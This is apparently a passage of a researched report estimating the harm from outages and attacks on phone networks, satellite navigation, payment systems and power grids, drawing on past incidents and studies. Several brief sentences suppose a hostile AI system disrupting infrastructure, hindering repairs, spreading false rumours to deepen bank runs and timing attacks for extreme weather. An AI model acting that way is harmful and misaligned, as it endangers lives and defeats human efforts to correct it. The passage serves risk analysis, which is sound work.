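These costs are not comparable because they count different things. The phone company's credits transferred money to its customers, and they don't measure what a shop lost when its card machine stopped working. Parametrix again counted only direct losses, this time at companies that rent Amazon's computers.

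The smallest of these failures, by number of people affected, was probably the deadliest. Ordinary calls on the Optus network still worked, so the company took most of the day to realise that emergency calls were failing. Early reports linked as many as four deaths to the failure, though police thought it unlikely to have contributed to one of them. Three deaths would be one for every 150 failed calls. Australia's emergency line takes roughly 30,000 calls a day, so a national failure at the same rate would mean about 200 deaths a day. This estimate is rough because it rests on very few deaths, and some of those patients might have died anyway. The rate could also be lower in a national outage, because people would know about the problem and drive to hospital or find a neighbour with a working phone.

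A partial failure can be worse for emergency calls than a complete one. A phone that finds no signal from its own network will normally place an emergency call through a competitor's. When Rogers' core network failed in Canada, its masts kept transmitting, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), so many phones stayed connected to Rogers and their emergency calls failed. Public warnings didn't reach Rogers phones either, and the failure disrupted Interac, which handles electronic payments between Canadian bank accounts.

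### Lost service and damaged equipment

Staff at Rogers deleted a filter while tidying up the settings of some routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. No equipment was broken, but the change flooded the central routers with more data than they could process, and they crashed within minutes. The change was part of an upgrade that an automated risk assessment had first rated as high-risk. The assessment lowered that rating after the earlier phases went well, so nobody had to test this change in a laboratory.

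Fixing the mistake took 26 hours, mainly because the engineers' phones and their remote access to the routers depended on the network that had failed. The company had to send them SIM cards from competitors and drive staff to distant sites. The engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Xona Partners also report that an executive warned two rival companies early that morning about possible cyberattacks. If an AI system disrupted a phone network, responders would face the same obstacles, and the AI might also interfere with the repairs.

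Amazon's engineers fixed the original fault in under three hours, then spent another 12 hours clearing backlogs and restarting systems that had failed because of it. Much of an outage caused by an attacker may likewise come after the attacker is stopped, even if the attacker has destroyed nothing.

Kyivstar took longer to recover because the attackers had wiped thousands of its servers. According to Ukraine's security service, they had been inside the network since at least May 2023, about seven months before they struck. Kyivstar could rebuild the servers in its own buildings from backups. In the Viasat attack, malware overwrote the memory of modems in customers' homes and businesses but left the satellite unharmed. Viasat shipped almost 30,000 replacement modems. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity on their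 automatic settings.

How long a satellite navigation outage lasts likewise depends on its cause. If someone drowns out the signals with radio noise, service returns when the noise stops. If someone corrupts the software that controls the satellites, service returns when engineers have restored and checked the software. If the satellites are destroyed, building and launching a new set would take years. The cause also affects what else fails. Inside GNSS's *Answering the Call for a GNSS Back-up* quotes a warning that a severe solar storm could disable other satellites and the power supply at the same time.

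### The cost of losing satellite navigation

No country has lost satellite navigation completely. In July 2019, Europe's Galileo system was out of service for about six days, and hardly anyone noticed because most receivers could also use GPS. Estimates of the damage from a complete loss therefore come from interviews and assumptions.

In a study for NIST, O'Connor and colleagues at the research institute RTI International estimated what a 30-day loss of all four satellite navigation systems would cost American businesses and consumers. Their central estimate is $30 billion, with a range of $16–35 billion. The cost could reach $45 billion if the outage happened in April or May, because many farmers plant with tractors that steer by satellite.

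About two-thirds of the $30 billion comes from shipping, ports and boating, which would lose around $10 billion according to ExecutiveGov's *US Would See $1B in Economic Losses During GPS Outage* (2019), and mobile phone networks, which would lose $9.8 billion. To estimate the phone networks' losses, the researchers asked seven experts how well the networks would work on each day of the outage, averaged the answers and multiplied the lost share of service by the industry's daily revenue of about $550 million. Phone company employees declined or ignored interview requests. The method values a day of mobile service at what customers pay for it, which leaves out most of the harm to businesses that can't operate without it.

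The British estimate is far higher relative to the size of the economy. London Economics' *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2023) puts the cost at £1.4 billion for a day and £7.6 billion for a week. For each use of satellite navigation, the consultancy compared normal operation with an outage in which people use whatever alternatives they have.

| UK sector | Loss over seven days | Main reason |
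|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | £3.5 billion | Call handlers can't locate callers or the nearest ambulance |
| Roads | £1.7 billion | Slower journeys, including for drivers who don't use navigation |
| Shipping and ports | £1.5 billion | Automatic cranes stop |
| Surveying | £0.5 billion | Surveyors depend on satellite positioning |
| Farming | £0.2 billion | Wasted seed, fuel and fertiliser, and lower yields |
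| Finance and mobile networks | None | Backup clocks last the week |

Johnsen and colleagues used a similar approach for Norway and estimated that a week-long outage would cost only 3.4 billion kroner, or a little over $300 million. More than half of that loss would fall on the oil and gas industry, whose ships and rigs use satellites to hold their position. Scaling the British figure to the size of Norway's economy would give about 17.5 billion kroner, five times as much.

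The losses are about 2% of the economy's output over the same period in the American study, 3% in the Norwegian one and 18% in the British one. Britain's roads and ports are more congested than Norway's, which explains some of the gap, but much of it comes from emergency services, which make up 46% of the British total and under 3% of the Norwegian one. In the Norwegian study, Johnsen and colleagues assumed that a far smaller share of emergency calls depends on satellite positioning. Someone reporting a heart attack at home can give the address, so the British assumption looks too pessimistic. Excluding emergency services, Britain would still lose about 10% of a week's output.

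London Economics also describes a local case in which someone jams the signals around the port of Dover for 24 hours. It suggests the economy could lose up to £334 million, the value of all the goods that pass through the port in a day. That is an upper bound on the loss of those goods, but most of them would only arrive late. The delay would still cause real losses if food spoiled or factories had to wait for parts.

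Better backups would reduce these figures. Improvements in holdover and other protections since 2017 had already cut the British estimate by £1.2 billion, and London Economics thinks existing and planned technology could almost halve the rest. Its separate report, *Resilient Time Dissemination*, found that companies have too little reason to pay for such technology, because much of the harm from a failure falls on others. In November 2025, the British government announced £155 million for systems that don't depend on satellites, according to its science department, DSIT. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for such backups, reports in *Impact of GNSS loss to UK* (2026) that Britain and France are starting to build ground-based radio and fibre-optic alternatives.

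### From a day to a month

News reports often quote O'Connor and colleagues' figure of $1 billion a day. This is an average over a 30-day outage, so it doesn't show what the first day would cost, and multiplying a single day's loss by 30 can be very misleading.

| Starting figure | Multiplied up | The study's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US mobile networks, first day: $37 million | $1.1 billion for 30 days | $9.8 billion |
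| US mobile networks, first week: $1.2 billion | $5.2 billion for 30 days | $9.8 billion |
| UK economy, one day: £1.4 billion | £10 billion for 7 days | £7.6 billion |

Multiplying one day's loss by the number of days underestimates the total for the American phone networks, because their clocks would hide the problem at first. The daily loss would rise from $37 million to $431 million, by which time the average mobile network would have lost more than three-quarters of its normal function. The same method overestimates the loss to the British economy.

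People adapt to an outage, which reduces the losses on later days. Drivers learn routes, dispatchers return to paper maps and ports move some containers by hand. When Kyivstar failed, many customers bought SIM cards from its competitors. But paper maps help only people who own them and can read them, and a competitor's network can take only so many new customers. Other losses get worse with time, as clocks drift, stocks run down and farmers miss the planting season.

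Scaling up the daily estimate puts the cost of a month-long outage in Britain at about £43 billion, while scaling up the weekly estimate gives about £33 billion. Neither figure accounts for backup clocks that last a week but not a month. Both are higher in dollars than the American estimate for a month, although the US economy is more than seven times larger. The choice of method therefore affects the estimate at least as much as the length of the outage does.

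### Hours, days and weeks

| Time since the failure | Likely effects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Failed emergency calls, payments and public warnings; slower ambulances and traffic; stopped port cranes | Real outages for phones and payments; studies for navigation |
| Days | Dropped calls and slow mobile data as clocks drift; queues at ports; late deliveries | Kyivstar for phone service; expert opinion for the rest |
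| Weeks | Possible loss of all mobile service; missed planting; businesses running out of parts or cash | Mostly expert opinion |

The experts disagree most about the last row. One told O'Connor and colleagues that American mobile networks would fail completely after about two weeks, while several others expected calls and text messages to keep working through the month.

No advanced economy has lost internet, phone and satellite navigation services together for weeks. Tonga came closest to losing both internet and phone services for that long. A volcanic eruption in January 2022 cut the undersea cable that connected its roughly 105,000 people to the rest of the world, and repairs took five weeks. Satellite links restored some calls within days. The eruption and tsunami did so much other damage that nobody can isolate the effect of losing the connection. Government-ordered shutdowns have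 lasted longer, but officials usually keep some services running for themselves.

Adding the existing estimates together would not fill the gap. It would count some losses twice, such as a delivery missed by a van that has neither directions nor a phone signal. It would also miss knock-on effects, because each study assumes that most other things still work. O'Connor and colleagues estimate that companies that track their vehicles would lose $4.1 billion over 30 days. They assume that drivers can still phone their dispatchers, but their own chapter on telecoms expects mobile service to be failing by then. Johnsen and colleagues say that capturing knock-on effects would take a model of the whole economy, which they did not build.

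## How much damage could an attack on payments and financial markets do?

Businesses that can't pay each other soon stop trading, so a failure in the payment system could spread through the whole economy. Most money exists only as entries in banks' records. An attacker might steal money, block payments or make the records unreliable, and the damage would be very different in each case.

### How a payment works

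Suppose a builder who banks with Bank A pays $10,000 to a timber merchant who banks with Bank B. The payment usually takes four steps:

1. The builder tells Bank A to pay. The bank checks that the instruction is genuine and that the builder has the money, then takes $10,000 off the builder's balance.
2. The two banks exchange the details of the payment and work out who owes what. This is clearing.
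3. The central bank takes $10,000 off Bank A's account and adds it to Bank B's. This is settlement. The money that banks keep in these accounts is their reserves.
4. Bank B adds $10,000 to the merchant's balance.

Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large payments, settles each payment separately, and a settled payment is final. Other systems offset payments against each other first. If Bank A owes Bank B $100 million and Bank B owes Bank A $90 million, only $10 million has to move. This netting lets banks make many payments with small reserves. CHIPS, a private American system, and CLS, which settles currency trades, each handled about $1.7 trillion a day in 2018.

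Payments are concentrated in a few banks. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) found in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that five banks sent nearly half of all Fedwire payments by value. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day in 2018, but the median bank sent less than $1 million. Netting systems such as CHIPS are also hard to replace. If CHIPS failed and banks sent its payments through Fedwire instead, the extra payments would be worth about three times the banks' reserves.

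### Theft, interruption and corrupted records

Theft is easier to measure than an interruption or corrupted records, because the victim can usually count what is missing. An interruption stops payments but leaves the balances correct. Banks can send the payments once their systems work again, although some customers will have changed their plans by then. If an attacker corrupts the records, banks no longer know how much each customer owns.

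Suppose an attacker starts altering a few balances on 1 March and the bank notices on 21 March. The backup from 20 March contains false balances, so the bank has to work out when the alterations began and restore the backup from the end of February. It then has to re-enter three weeks of payments and check them against other banks' records. Some customers will have spent money they never had. Settled payments are final, so the bank may have to go to court to recover that money.

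### When a large bank can't pay

Eisenbach and colleagues used real Fedwire payments from 2018 to simulate an attack on each of the five most active banks. In the simulation, the attacked bank can't send payments for one day but still receives them, because Fedwire credits its account even if the bank's computers have failed. The bank therefore accumulates reserves that other banks were expecting to use.

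The researchers counted another bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves were more than two standard deviations below their recent average. For a bank that normally holds $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, the threshold would be $8 billion. An impaired bank has much less cash than usual, but it isn't bankrupt and may still make all its payments.

On average, the attack impaired 6% of institutions, but these held 38% of bank assets, excluding those of the attacked bank. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), puts the impaired share of the network at 31%. In another of the working paper's simulations, a company that manages data for several large and medium-sized banks failed, which impaired an average of 60% of the network by assets.

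These figures are averages over the year, but an attacker could choose a worse day. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) point out that a cyberattack's target and timing are not random, unlike a storm's. In the original simulation, the worst day of the year was about 63% worse than the average one.

A bank that notices missing payments may hold on to its cash to protect itself. The researchers modeled this by assuming that a bank stops paying for the rest of the day once the gap between its outgoing and incoming payments exceeds its largest gap of 2018. This hoarding raised the share of impaired banks by only about 1%, because a bank that hoards also keeps its own reserves up. But it added unsent payments worth about 0.75 times the country's daily output. The total, including the attacked bank's own unsent payments, averaged more than 2.5 times daily output, or over $200 billion.

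That comparison doesn't measure lost output, since a country can't lose more than a day's output in a day. The same money moves through Fedwire many times, often to pay for financial trades, and the daily total in 2018 was more than 30 times daily output. Most of the payments that hoarding stopped were transfers between banks, which banks may be able to offset against each other or send through a backup system. The study doesn't estimate how much output the economy would lose.

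### Payments delayed and output lost

Suppose a bank that normally sends $200 billion a day can send nothing on Monday but clears the whole backlog on Tuesday. A tenth of the payments are for goods and services, and buyers permanently cancel 5% of those purchases, worth $1 billion. They spend $600 million of that elsewhere. All these figures are invented.

| Effect of the missed day | Amount | Lost to the economy |
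|---|---|---|
| Payments that arrive a day late | $200 billion | Nothing |
| One day's interest at 4% a year | $22 million | Nothing, because the attacked bank gains what the recipients miss |
| Purchases that buyers cancel | $1 billion | $400 million |
| Overtime and emergency repairs | $100 million | $100 million |

The economy loses $500 million, or 0.25% of the value delayed. The loss would probably grow faster than the length of the outage, because firms would miss payrolls and run out of stock. After five days, $1 trillion of payments would be late, including $100 billion for goods and services. If buyers cancelled 20% of those purchases and again spent 60% of the money elsewhere, the lost output would be $8 billion, 20 times the lost output from a one-day outage.

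Banks can catch up after a payment system fails for several hours, as they did in February 2025 when a hardware fault stopped T2, the euro area's equivalent of Fedwire. The European Central Bank kept the system open late so that banks could clear the backlog. Some people received wages and pensions late, but the payments weren't lost.

### What central banks can and can't replace

A central bank can create reserves in any amount, so when payments fail to arrive, it can lend banks the missing money. The attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged banks' offices and communications in New York, and some banks could receive payments but not send them. The Federal Reserve lent about $46 billion the next day, and the payment system recovered.

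In the New York Fed simulation, the shortfall averages $122 billion on the first day and reaches $1 trillion by the fifth if the attacked bank still can't send payments. Lending banks that $1 trillion would have expanded the Federal Reserve's balance sheet by over 20% in 2018, but the Federal Reserve added more than $2 trillion in about two months in spring 2020. The loans would be fairly safe, because the missing reserves would be in the attacked bank's account and would reach the other banks once it sent the delayed payments. Regulators could also suspend rules on minimum reserves.

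Central banks could help much less if the records were wrong. An emergency loan would let Bank B keep paying, but it wouldn't show which of Bank B's customers should have received money from Bank A. Eisenbach and colleagues acknowledge that lending can't solve this problem. They calculate that if the missing payments never arrived and the other banks had to treat them as losses, the worst-hit 5% of affected banks would lose at least 37% of their tier-1 capital, the main cushion that protects a bank from insolvency.

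The authorities could declare a bank holiday, closing banks while staff rebuild the records. That would stop further payments based on false balances, but also many correct ones. A government could instead provide a backup system for the most important markets. Individual banks have little reason to fund one because much of the benefit would go to others.

Regulators have begun to test this kind of failure. The Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test involved corrupted data in retail payments. Its policy committee wants important payments to go through on the day they are due, but accepts that rushing could do more harm if the data are unreliable. In 2024, the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover from an attack on the databases of their core systems, and had 28 of them carry out a recovery test. It found that the banks had recovery plans but needed to improve them.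 Even if a bank can restore its own database, it may still struggle to agree with hundreds of other banks on who paid whom.

In the United States, banks that belong to an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor store a protected copy of customer account data every night. These copies should work well if a bank detects corrupted data within hours, but they help less if the attacker has been altering balances for weeks. Central banks have handled short interruptions well, but neither they nor commercial banks have had to rebuild a very large bank's records after an attack.

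### What past incidents cost

| Incident | What happened | What limited the damage | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | US share prices plunged within minutes and mostly recovered within half an hour | A five-second pause in futures trading; exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades | Nearly $1 trillion in share values, mostly temporary |
| Bangladesh Bank, February 2016 | Hackers tried to transfer almost $1 billion from its account at the New York Fed | Banks blocked most transfers and recovered $20 million sent to Sri Lanka | $81 million reached the Philippines, of which about $15 million soon came back |
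| ION, January 2023 | Ransomware disabled software that brokers used to process derivatives trades | Brokers processed trades by hand | No overall estimate |
| ICBC, November 2023 | Ransomware stopped the US arm of China's largest bank from settling trades in US government bonds | Staff sent settlement details by hand, and the parent bank provided money | No overall estimate |

During the flash crash, which was not a cyberattack, a trading halt gave traders time to see that prices had lost touch with what the companies were worth. Exchanges could then cancel the trades at the most absurd prices because they had reliable records of prices before the crash. But exchanges don't always cancel mistaken trades. In 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital lost the firm over $440 million in 45 minutes, and most of its trades stood. Other traders gained much of that money, so the economy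 as a whole lost much less than Knight did.

A trading halt can't repair a bank or deliver a missing payment, and it prevents investors from selling assets to raise cash. Manual processing worked for ION and ICBC because the rest of the system still functioned. But Fedwire handles several hundred thousand payments a day, far more than staff could process by hand.

Barbosa, Chen and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) concluded in a chapter of its April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* that no cyber incident had yet threatened the whole financial system. Financial firms had reported almost $12 billion in direct losses since 2004. The researchers estimated that the largest loss at any one financial firm in a given country would be $152 million in a typical year and about $2.2 billion once a decade. Those figures exclude lost future business and harm to other firms.

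### Bank runs

If depositors expect a bank to run out of cash, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do. A run can now be very fast. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, on a single day in March 2023, even though there had been no cyberattack. Three days later, the US government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, which helped stop the panic from spreading further.

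Barbosa and colleagues found no significant bank run caused by a cyberattack. Smaller American banks lost about 5% of their deposits over the year and a half after an attack, which is slow enough for a bank to manage. False rumours have caused faster withdrawals. In June 2014, customers of First Investment Bank, Bulgaria's largest domestic bank, withdrew 10% of its retail deposits after emails and social media posts suggested that it was short of cash. Withdrawals slowed once the government arranged emergency credit.

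The IMF researchers calculated that if about 80 large banks around the world each lost 25% of their retail deposits in a run, about 60% of the banks would fall below the required level of easily sold assets. A bank below that level hasn't necessarily failed, since the assets are there for emergencies. A quarter of retail deposits is also an extreme outflow for a large bank, because governments insure most household savings.

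A cyberattack can hinder a bank run as well as cause one. Customers who can't reach their accounts can't withdraw anything, so they have little reason to rush. But they may withdraw money from other banks that they fear will be next. An AI system could make this worse by combining a real outage with false rumours, since the outage would give people more reason to doubt official reassurances.

### The $3.5 trillion scenario

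The best-known estimate for a much larger attack comes from another Lloyd's of London scenario. *Lloyd’s systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (2023) estimates that an attack on a major payment system would cost the world $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled three versions of the attack, and $3.5 trillion is the average of the three, weighted by probability.

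| Version | Chance within five years | Lost output over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | Roughly $9 trillion, implied by the average |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion |

By far the most likely version of the attack would therefore cost $2.2 trillion, not $3.5 trillion. Lloyd's estimates the expected loss at $140 billion, which accounts for the strong chance that no such attack happens.

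Lloyd's probabilities are unclear. It gives the major version a 3.32% chance over five years but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16% chance of happening in that time. If the 1-in-30 figure is correct, and the other two versions follow the same pattern, the expected loss is several times higher.

The losses are hard to check because Lloyd's didn't specify in its announcement how long payments would be down or whether the attack would corrupt records. Lloyd's also had over a fifth of the world's cyber insurance market by premiums, so it benefits if companies worry about such attacks. The average loss is 18 times the highest figure in Lloyd's 2019 ransomware scenario, although part of the gap may come from counting losses over five years.

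A loss of $3.5 trillion equals about 12 days of world output, and $16 trillion equals about eight weeks. An outage of a few days would be unlikely to cost that much if the records were intact, because most payments would be delayed rather than lost. Losses in the trillions are more plausible if banks can't agree on their records for weeks, or if the attack starts a financial crisis that continues after payments resume.

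A crisis is more likely if banks are already weak. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report that in the adverse scenario of the IMF's latest stress test, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would fall below the regulatory minimum for capital, up from 18% a year earlier. The IMF economists list cyberattacks as a separate risk and don't describe the test as simulating one, so an attack during a downturn could leave more banks short of capital than in the test, at a time when governments with high debts would find it harder to rescue them.

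## How many people could attacks on power grids and industrial plants kill?

An attack on a power station's computers can stop pumps, open valves and cut off electricity, while an attack on a bank's computers can only change its records. The computers that run physical equipment are called industrial control systems. In a boiler, for example, a sensor measures the pressure, and a controller adjusts the fuel supply to keep the pressure near a target. On a power grid, similar systems operate switches at distant substations and match power stations' output to the amount of electricity customers use.

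To prevent explosions, a plant that handles dangerous materials normally has a safety system separate from its control system. The safety system has its own sensors and computers, and it shuts the process down when the temperature or pressure passes a fixed limit. The plant also has mechanical backups, such as a spring-loaded valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. The valve has no software, so nobody can alter it over a network.

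Suppose, to use invented figures, that a plant's control system, safety system and valve each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together by accident one time in a million. But if an attacker has taken over both computer systems, only the valve is left, and the chance of disaster rises to one in 100. It therefore matters whether the safety system is really separate from the control system. If it is, an attack is more likely to shut the plant down than to blow it up.

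### Switching equipment off and destroying it

Many blackouts happen because automatic switches disconnect overloaded power lines and generators before they burn out. In March 1989, a solar storm left 6 million people in Quebec without power for nine hours. According to *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019), seven protective devices disconnected equipment almost simultaneously, the grid's voltage collapsed within 93 seconds, and this collapse probably saved the grid's transformers from overheating. The same storm destroyed a large transformer at a nuclear power station in New Jersey.

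In August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The physicist William Graham told a 2008 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), that protective equipment had prevented any damage to the power system and that power returned within two days. According to the official report, *August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004), some parts of the United States didn't get power back for four days. Even an undamaged grid takes time to restart, because operators have to bring power stations and customers back gradually to keep supply and demand in balance.

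An attacker who only switches equipment off has to keep interfering to prolong the blackout, but if the attacker destroys large transformers, replacing them may take years.

### Confirmed attacks on physical equipment

| Attack | What it affected | Outage | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges | No power outage | None |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 electricity customers | 1–6 hours | None |
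| Ukraine, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity demand | About an hour | None |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | The safety system of a petrochemical plant | No power outage, but the plant shut down | None |
| Poland, December 2025 | Over 30 wind and solar farms, two heat and power plants, and a manufacturer | A short stoppage at one plant, with no loss of heat or electricity to customers | None |

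Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, is the only one of the five known to have destroyed a large amount of machinery. In 2015, Ukrainian engineers drove to the affected substations and switched the power back on by hand. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the security company Dragos, later argued that the attackers in 2016 had also tried to cause lasting physical damage, but that this part of the attack failed.

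The Triton attack is more worrying because it targeted equipment meant to prevent explosions and gas leaks. The intruders apparently made a mistake that caused the safety system to shut the plant down, which revealed their presence. Nobody has established what they planned to do next. The attack showed that outsiders can reach a safety system, but also that tampering with such a system may cause it to stop the plant.

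The Polish attacks came during snowstorms and freezing weather. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), the attackers damaged equipment at the wind and solar farms and cut the farms' contact with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating electricity. At a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, security software blocked the attackers' destructive program. They got further at a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people, where they stopped the steam turbine and water treatment system, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The plant's operators responded quickly enough to keep the heat on.

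In January 2024, a computer attack in Lviv, Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heating for about two days in freezing weather. No deaths were reported from it either. Russian missiles and drones have caused far longer outages in Ukraine than any of these computer attacks.

The death toll has been low partly because such attacks take a lot of work. Equipment varies from site to site, so attackers usually have to study each power station or factory, often for months. This would be less of an obstacle for an AI system that could study hundreds of sites at once. Such a system could also interfere with repairs or wait for extreme weather. But it would still face mechanical safety devices and staff who can operate equipment by hand.

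### How many people blackouts kill

No known cyberattack has caused a long blackout, so the best evidence on deaths comes from blackouts caused by accidents and storms. The table uses excess deaths because death certificates rarely mention a power cut.

| Blackout | Typical length | Weather | Excess deaths (range) | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, August 2003 | Up to about 28 hours | Hot | About 90 | 11 |
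| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Months | Hot, after a hurricane | 2,975 (2,658–3,290) | 900 |
| Texas, February 2021 | Hours to days | Very cold | 702 (426–978) | 24 |
| Spain, April 2025 | About 10 hours | Mild | 167 (28–300) | 4 |

The New York estimate comes from *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012), which compared deaths during the blackout with the pattern from 1987 to 2005. It found that accidental deaths more than doubled and deaths from disease rose by 25%. People aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable, according to the review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. Possible reasons include closed pharmacies, slower ambulances and having to climb stairs when the lifts stopped.

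The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 affected more than 50 million people, mostly in Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the official investigation, which attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including poor voltage control and the rapid disconnection of Spanish power stations. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

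Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal from the 2025 Iberian blackout. Four of the eight involved fires or fumes from makeshift lighting, heating or power. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, mostly among women aged 85 or older, but found no clear increase in Portugal. Deaths in Spain rose on the two days after the blackout, not on the day itself. The increase was no longer clear over the whole week, possibly because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they would have otherwise.

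The increase in Spain may also be partly chance. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimates 147 more deaths than expected over three days, with a range from 35 fewer to 330 more. Of the 161 other three-day spring periods it examined from recent years, 11 had larger increases.

Texas's final count was 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, including 161 from hypothermia and 19 from carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Insurance Journal (2022). But the state counted a death only if a medical certifier had linked it to the storm, according to its health department, Texas DSHS (2021). BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated 702 excess deaths in one week, excluding deaths from COVID-19. That estimate covers the storm as well as the blackout, but KUT (2021) reports that neighbouring states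 with the same weather and no widespread outages had no such spike.

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017 and caused a blackout that lasted months. A survey led by Harvard researchers found that the average household went 84 days without electricity and 68 without running water before the end of the year. The last customers waited about 11 months for power. The government first counted 64 deaths, but researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018. The Harvard team estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, with an uncertainty range of 793 to 8,498, and attributed about a third of deaths after the hurricane to delayed or interrupted medical care.

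### Duration, weather and medical dependence

Longer outages kill more people. Dividing the death rates in the table by the approximate length of each outage gives about ten deaths per million people for each day without power in New York, Spain and Puerto Rico, and about 20 in Texas. The Texas figure is based on a University of Houston survey in which 69% of Texans said they had lost power, for an average of 42 hours.

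The first three figures are similar partly by luck. The Spanish estimate is very uncertain, and the Puerto Rican one includes deaths from the hurricane itself. So ten deaths per million per day is only a rough guide, and it could be much too low for a large outage without outside help.

Extreme temperatures make an outage more dangerous because heating and air conditioning fail when people need them most, but the effect isn't always visible in the statistics. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite an 11% rise in deaths over three days after a typhoon cut off power in Tokyo in 2019, while *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect from an outage in the Tokyo area.

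People who depend on medical equipment or nursing care are at risk in any weather. In New York, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment at home, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Dialysis patients need a working clinic several times a week, so an outage that lasts a few days can kill them.

Storms often cut off power to some nursing homes and not others, which allows an unusually direct comparison. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, a study of Florida after Hurricane Irma in 2017, found that residents of homes that lost power were about 25% more likely to die within seven days and about 10% more likely to die within 30 days. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* also linked higher mortality to losing power or water, which 231 of 1,174 Texas nursing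 homes reported in the 2021 storm.

### What a damaged grid could cost

The best-known scenario for a destructive cyberattack on a grid is *Business Blackout*, which Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published in 2015. In it, malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and cuts off power to 93 million people. Some customers get power back within a day, while others wait weeks. The American economy loses $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

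Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but technically possible. A US government test in 2007 showed that a computer attack can wreck a generator, but no known attack has wrecked even one on a working grid, let alone 50 at once.

The scenario includes a rise in deaths, but its main results are in dollars. At ten deaths per million people per day, about 930 people would die each day that all 93 million were without power. If the average customer went without power for a week, the total would be about 6,500, or 13,000 at the rate seen in the Texas freeze. Either toll would be far higher than that of any cyberattack so far, but much lower than that of a major pandemic.

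Estimates of even longer outages come mostly from research on solar storms, which can damage many transformers at once. The 2019 review describes a simulation in which a storm as strong as one in 1921 damages or destroys more than 300 American transformers and leaves 130 million people without power. The National Academy of Sciences used a presentation of this simulation to estimate that full recovery could take 4 to 10 years. The electricity industry's reliability organisation expects only a short period of instability, because the grid would fail before most transformers overheated. Neither analysis is easy to check, since the simulation relies on private software and the industry didn't test its analysis against past storms.

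### Would a year without power kill 90% of Americans?

The most extreme claim about blackouts is that a year without electricity would kill up to 90% of Americans, or about 300 million people. It comes up mainly in discussions of an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electronics over a huge area. Some researchers have considered using an EMP as a last resort against an AI system.

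The figure appears in the transcript of the 2008 hearing. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett said he had read the manuscript of a novel, *One Second After*, in which 90% of Americans die within a year of such an attack. He asked Graham, who chaired a commission set up by Congress to study EMP, whether this was realistic. Graham replied that it was "in the correct range". He acknowledged that nobody had experience of such a collapse, but thought that about 30 million people could survive in a mainly rural economy.

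Others then repeated the claim with more authority than it deserved. According to Power Magazine, former CIA director James Woolsey told a Senate committee that there were two estimates of deaths within about a year, two-thirds of the population and 90%. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes another member of Graham's commission as saying that the commission expected tens of millions of deaths, and perhaps far more. The 2019 review found no published model behind the 90% figure.

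Graham reasoned mainly from the population of the United States before it had electricity, which was about 30 million around 1860. The commission made a similar comparison in 2017, according to the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water*. It said the country had fewer than 60 million people in the 1800s, and that many of them had survival skills that most people now lack.

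But the country could feed more people without electricity than it had in 1860. In the mid-1930s, it had about 127 million people, and only about one in ten American farms had electricity. That comparison is imperfect too, because cities had power by then and farms still had horses. Modern farms need diesel, fertiliser and spare parts from industries that would also have stopped.

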